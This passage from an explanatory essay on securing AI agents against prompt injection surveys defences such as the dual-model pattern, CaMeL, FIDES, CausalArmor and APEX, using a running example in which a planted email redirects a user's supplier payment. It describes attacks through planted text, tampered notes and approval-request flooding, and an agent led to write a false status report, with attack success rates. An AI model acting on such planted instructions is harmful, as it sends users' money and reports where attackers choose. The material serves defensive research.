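CLAUDE.md holds a project's standing instructions, such as how to run its tests or a rule never to force-push. The classifier reads the same text as Claude, so a single line can guide both. But the file is usually in the project's folder, where colleagues can edit it, and a project downloaded from the internet may include a CLAUDE.md written by a stranger.

There is good reason to show it to the checker anyway, because most of the security instructions people write in these files would otherwise depend on Claude alone. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined whether Claude Code's permission rules could enforce these instructions. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of them, and human reviewers confirmed only about a third of the matches in their sample. The permission rules can't enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because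 they match commands and file paths and don't inspect file contents.

Anthropic is stricter about the classifier's own settings. Users can write rules that tell the classifier what to allow, but it ignores rules stored in the project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own exceptions. The same reasoning seems to apply to a line in CLAUDE.md that permits force-pushing in the project. Anthropic says that only a user's message can express the explicit intent that clears a soft denial, but it doesn't specify how much weight the classifier gives a permissive line in the file.

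As with the register of limits described earlier, it would be safer to let the file add restrictions but never remove them. This is difficult because the file also contains descriptions, which can act as permissions. For example, "The server at this address is our test system" states no rule, but it could lead a checker to treat deleting the server's data as harmless.

Maya's equivalent would be a line such as "Supplier moved to account B in March" in a shared page of office notes. Before a checker relies on a line like that, the harness could find out who last changed it and show Maya any change she hasn't reviewed. A team that shares a project can do much the same by requiring a second person to approve edits to CLAUDE.md. The team still needs the deny rules described earlier, in settings that an administrator controls, to block actions that must never run regardless of the file's contents.

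## Labels that follow untrusted content to the tool call

A language model used as a checker has to judge whether Maya wanted a payment, and it can be wrong. A harness can avoid some of these judgements by recording where each value in a tool call came from and applying fixed rules to that record. Account B came from the email in T3, and the payment tool doesn't accept account numbers from emails, so the harness blocks the payment however genuine the email looks.

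In what security engineers call information-flow control, the harness labels each piece of data when it arrives, gives the same label to anything a program or model produces from it, and checks the labels before a tool call runs. Passing the labels on is the hard part, because a language model mixes everything it reads and nobody can reliably tell which input produced which word of the output.

### The dual-model pattern

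One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that acts. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two models and an ordinary program:

- The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. The design assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment.
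- The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tool calls and moves data between the two models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. It then sends a request to summarize `$VAR1`, and the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the output as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then sends a request to show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model receives only the names of the variables, so a command in the email can't reach it.

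The one exception is when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection, and an attacker can also trick users into copying the text to that model.

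Researchers at Google DeepMind found another flaw two years later. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps. But the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and an attacker who can write to the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. Account B is the same kind of value as Bob's address.

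### CaMeL

The DeepMind team's own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where values come from. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. Where a line needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
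3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values the program derived from which others.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy, which can allow the call, deny it or require the user's approval.

For one of Maya's invoices, the program might look like this:

```
emails  = read_inbox()
invoice = quarantined_model("Extract the supplier, account and amount", emails)
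pay(payee=invoice.supplier, account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The emails come from outside, so everything in `invoice` does too. If the policy allows payments only to accounts that Maya has approved, the interpreter stops at the third line and prompts her. The untagged plan described earlier would have run that line.

Willison prefers this design to filters that recognise attacks. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is not secure enough, because attackers will look for the other 1%. The design also helps with privacy, since the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. But somebody has to write and update the policies, and the DeepMind team concedes that users may tire of the approval requests.

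Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated banking, travel and office settings. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in 2025, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

*APEX* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, reports newer results for CaMeL with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 76% of AgentDojo tasks and the undefended agent completed 89%. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 1.1% of cases on AgentDojo and 13.8% on a second benchmark, which puts the attacker's own tools alongside the legitimate ones. On part of that second benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 10.8% to 26.3% when the attacker adapted to the defence.

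Those rates are surprisingly high for a system with a provable guarantee, but the guarantee covers only what the policies forbid. A missing rule for an added tool could explain some of the failures. The team that ran the test also had an interest in its own system doing better.

### FIDES

CaMeL has to write its program before the agent reads anything, but Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose one call at a time, as Maya's assistant does. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) published FIDES, with a tutorial and code, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

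FIDES gives data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. Following Biba's rule, FIDES labels an output untrusted if any input is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. Suppose Maya, her accountant and her partner may read one file, and the accountant, the partner and a supplier may read another. Only the accountant and the partner may read a text written from both.

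Each time a tool returns a result, FIDES goes through these steps:

1. It reads the label on the result. A tool can label the whole result or each field separately.
2. If adding the result would not lower the integrity of the context or restrict who may read it, the model sees the result. Otherwise, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have an isolated model answer a question about it in a fixed format. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label.
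4. When the model proposes a call, FIDES checks the labels on the call and on each argument against the policy for that tool.

The policy can set different rules for different arguments of a tool call. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. If the model has read the emails, they may have influenced its choice of recipient, so FIDES blocks the message. If the emails have stayed in a variable, the model chose the recipient without seeing them, so the policy can allow the message even though its body is untrusted.

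With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, attacks worked again, so storing text in variables isn't enough protection by itself. In that setup, using variables also reduced the number of tasks completed by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. These models are now old, and a current one may work better with variables it can't read.

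### Labels for T1 to T6

If Maya's assistant had used FIDES, with the emails in a variable and a separate label on each value, her session would have looked like this:

| Turn | Labelled item | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Maya's request | High |
| T2 | The call to read her inbox | High |
| T3 | The emails, stored in a variable | Low |
| T4 | The three steps of the plan | High, because the model planned them without reading the emails |
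| T4 | The supplier's name, account B and the 4,200 euros | Low, because they come from the emails |
| T5 | "Looks good, go ahead" | High, but it contains no payment details |
| T6 | The decision to make a payment | High |
| T6 | The account argument, B | Low |

A payment policy sets a minimum level for each argument. If aⱼ is an argument of the call, rⱼ is the level the tool requires for it, and I is integrity as before, then the call may run only if

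$$I(a_j) \ge r_j \quad \text{for every argument } j$$

The account determines who gets the money, so the policy should require a high level for it. Account B has a low level, so T6 stops. Maya's "go ahead" doesn't change this, because she permitted a payment but didn't endorse an account.

The harness can now show her the approval card described earlier and use the number's label to fill in its source. If she phones the supplier and confirms the change, the harness records her endorsement of account B for this payment, and the tool call can run.

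Strict labels can also block a correct payment. Suppose the plan looks up the supplier's usual account, account A, in Maya's records, using the name on an invoice that came by email. FIDES gives a tool's result the lowest integrity of the tool's arguments and the data it read, so account A would also rank low. The rule is there because an email that names the wrong supplier could make the assistant pay the wrong business.

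A developer can solve this by having the isolated model choose the name from a list of Maya's suppliers and writing a rule that accepts that choice. A thief could still influence which supplier gets paid, but couldn't add an account. The policy could also accept an amount from an email if it equals the amount on the matching order.

### One email can lower everything after it

Without variables, the whole context ranks low after T3, which blocks even the payment to Maya's landlord. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. In the worst case, every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The harness then has to block most calls or ask about most of them.

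Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how fast labels spread when several agents share a task. They generated thousands of random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without using a language model. They made some calls depend on the results of others and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that receives sensitive data keeps the label permanently. The labels here mark secrets, but labels for untrusted text would spread the same way.

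The layout of the agents affected the share of calls that ran under the sensitive label or introduced it. With five agents and 20 calls, four of them sensitive, sending everything through a central orchestrator raised that share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout, in which agents talk directly and only when the task requires it. Arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about three points.

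Using more agents reduced the spread, because each agent sees less of the task. But in the most connected layouts, the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped.

Labels spread in all of these layouts, even the ideal one. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a way to remove labels. Their figures don't measure how much work an assistant would lose, though, because a label blocks a call only if the tool's policy requires a cleaner label.

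### Keeping the label from spreading

Variables and isolated models can keep untrusted text out of the main context. This works well unless the assistant has to read that text to decide what to do next. If a user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, for example, the model has to read the tasks. Opening the variable that holds them lowers the context's trust level, and the policy may then block the calls that the tasks need.

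Restricting the form of an answer can help. FIDES includes a value's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no and still reject untrusted free text. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls one bit, which is too little to hold a planted instruction. But one bit can do a lot of harm if it decides whether a payment goes out. An account number also has a strict format, but a thief who controls it can redirect a payment. The policy must therefore depend on both how the answer will be used and how much information it can carry.

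*AgentKernel* (2026) labels each saved memory instead of the whole session. The system then has to work out which sources support each memory, and an attacker can write text that makes this harder.

Such errors can be frequent. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with a newer tracker, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios, half of which had untrusted data that influenced the result.

| | FIDES | NeuroTaint |
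|---|---|---|
| Real influences missed, of 200 | 92 | 13 |
| False alarms, of 200 | 106 | 16 |

FIDES missed 25 of 30 influences that passed from one session or agent to another, and 23 of 40 that worked through the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave most of these out, because blocking them all would forbid too many calls once an agent has read something secret. NeuroTaint's developers ran the comparison, so the scenarios may suit their system better. Still, the result suggests that a tracker can raise too many alarms and miss real attacks at the same time.

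The remaining option is to let someone deliberately raise the label on a single value. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for groups of agents, a label stays until an explicit release rule applies, and a model's explanation can't remove it. That would prevent T4 from clearing account B by reporting it as fact. But developers have to define the labels and the rules for blocking and release before they can use SafeFlow for a new kind of work.

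*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also cites work that reduces the number of approval requests by combining endorsement with plans chosen to avoid low-integrity data.

### Estimating what influenced the call

A label covers everything that could have influenced a call, which is usually more than what actually influenced it. Some systems therefore try to measure the actual influence. The best documented is *CausalArmor* (2026), by Kim, Parmar and colleagues, most of whom work at Google.

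When the agent proposes a sensitive call, CausalArmor removes one part of the context at a time and checks how much less likely the call becomes. If Y is the call, |Y| its length in tokens, C the context and X the part removed, then the influence of X is

$$\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \text{ without } X)}{|Y|}$$

The makers of commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so CausalArmor estimates them with a small open model, Gemma 3 12B. In ordinary use, the user's request should have the most influence on a sensitive call. If a tool result has more influence, CausalArmor has another model remove instructions from that result. It also replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, and the agent then chooses again.

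Kim and colleagues tested this on DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker reads the conversation and plants text in an online shop's catalogue to suit it. These are the results with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Relative time without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| PiGuard, a trained filter | 55.1% | 5.6% | 1.16 |
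| CausalArmor | 71.0% | 3.7% | 1.38 |

CausalArmor stopped slightly more attacks than the filter and reduced task completion far less, but made the agent 38% slower. In another experiment, relevant to T4, the team cleaned the tool results but left the agent's later reasoning in place. The average success rate of attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, since that reasoning could still contain the attacker's idea.

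Kim and colleagues also prove a bound. If an agent takes T steps and M malicious actions are possible, then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

Here β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when no untrusted text is present, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text still favours that action. The bound assumes both are positive, so it applies only if the cleaning has worked.

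The cleaning probably wouldn't help Maya, because it removes instructions and keeps facts, and account B reached the assistant as a fact. CausalArmor might not even flag T3, because T4 repeats the account number, so removing T3 alone would leave the payment almost as likely. An honest invoice is also a problem, because Maya never typed account A either, and a correct payment to it could depend just as heavily on an email.

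The method therefore works better against planted commands than against false facts. Its developers recommend combining it with other controls, such as confirmation for risky actions, and warn that an attacker could avoid detection by spreading the influence over several pieces of text.

### Three kinds of harmful action

*APEX* divides attacks into three classes by what the user's request allows. In the first, the action or one of its arguments was never authorised. In the second, the action was authorised, but it used information in a way the task didn't endorse. In the third, the task endorsed both the action and the use of information, but the result is still harmful, as when a user asks for a reply based on an email thread whose contents an attacker controls.

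Maya's request in T1 is too vague to settle which class T6 belongs to. These examples show how labels would deal with each:

| Class | Example | Can labels stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effect | Maya allows payments only to accounts she has used before, and the assistant pays account B | Yes, if the payment tool requires a high label for the account |
| Unendorsed influence | A supplier has two accounts in Maya's records, and a planted email makes the assistant choose the old one | Yes, if the label covers the choice as well as the number |
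| Harm within what was authorised | Maya tells the assistant to use whatever account the supplier's latest email gives, and it pays account B | Only by also blocking what she asked for |

In the second example, the old account number comes from Maya's own records, so a system that labels only the source of the number would let the payment through. FIDES would stop the payment if the model had read the email before choosing the number, because the context would then have a low trust label. But FIDES might not stop it if the developer had written a rule that accepts any choice from Maya's list.

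Labels can get lost when a model rewrites text, so APEX doesn't pass them through the model. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX turns the request into a contract that states the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. When the agent proposes an action, one check tries to rebuild every argument from the contract and the record of earlier tool calls, and rejects the action if it can't.

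In the other check, APEX substitutes random tokens for pieces of untrusted text that the task shouldn't need. If one of these tokens appears in a proposed call, the agent must have used information it had no reason to use.

The attack success rate was 0% on five of the six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 88.7% without a defence. The importance of each check varied by benchmark. On the benchmark that includes the attacker's own tools, removing the first check let 57.6% of attacks succeed, while removing the tokens made no difference. On another, which plants text in tool descriptions, removing the tokens raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6.5%.

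These results come from the system's developers, and they depend on a model turning the request into the right contract. T1 would be hard to turn into a contract because "deal with this month's supplier invoices" doesn't say where account numbers may come from. APEX also can't fully express a request like "execute the TODOs in this email", where the user lets someone else's text determine the actions. It excludes the third class from its guarantee.

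### If the model obeys every attack

The systems above mostly assume that planted text sometimes fools the model. In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which the model always obeys the attacker, tries every variant of every attack in a library, and can also flood the user with approval requests. The test covers 13 tasks and 12 tools and scores the worst action in each run from 0 to 10.

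| Defence | Runs with an unauthorised action | Runs with a severe one | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Warnings, marked text and a detector model | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Fixed rules tied to the task | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Fixed rules, human approval and tracking | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |
| Human approval and tracking, without fixed rules | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |

These figures come from a simulation, though the rules and tools are real code. "Tracking" means the harness records whether the session has read untrusted content and, if it has, sends more actions to a person for review. The simulated person catches 90% of bad requests at first, and a smaller share with each extra request.

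Without fixed rules, approval failed because the attacker could keep asking. Allowing only one request per run reduced severe actions from 100% to 17%. This supports capping requests, but a cap is much weaker than a rule that denies the action.

Asking a person only about the most dangerous actions added nothing to the fixed rules, which already blocked those actions. Harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 because a person reviewed less serious actions after the session had read untrusted content. This review required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task, which is a lot for someone like Maya. When the tracking failed completely, harm returned to 0.69 but rose no higher, because the rules didn't depend on the tracking.

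The result for the fixed rules follows partly from how they were written, since they permit exactly what the test counts as authorised. A real developer has to write the rules without knowing in advance exactly what should be authorised, and small mistakes matter. Of 33 working variants of the attacks, simple checks on the arguments let through 18, more careful checks six, and the rules tied to the task one.

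Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the fixed rules with two small open models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B. The 1.5B model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of 156 runs, and the rules let two of these attacks through. The 7B model proposed it in 84% of 156 runs, and the rules let 12 through. The attacks on the Qwen models didn't adapt to the defence, and nobody has yet run the approval and tracking parts of this study with a real model.

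All 14 successful attacks came from the same task. The agent's job was to write a status report, and the planted text made it write a false one. Stricter checks on the tool call's arguments can't prevent this kind of harm, because the agent was authorised to write the report.

According to the study, fixed rules also don't solve cases where a legitimate tool-call argument has to come from untrusted data. When Maya first pays a new supplier, for example, a label can only make the assistant stop and ask her.
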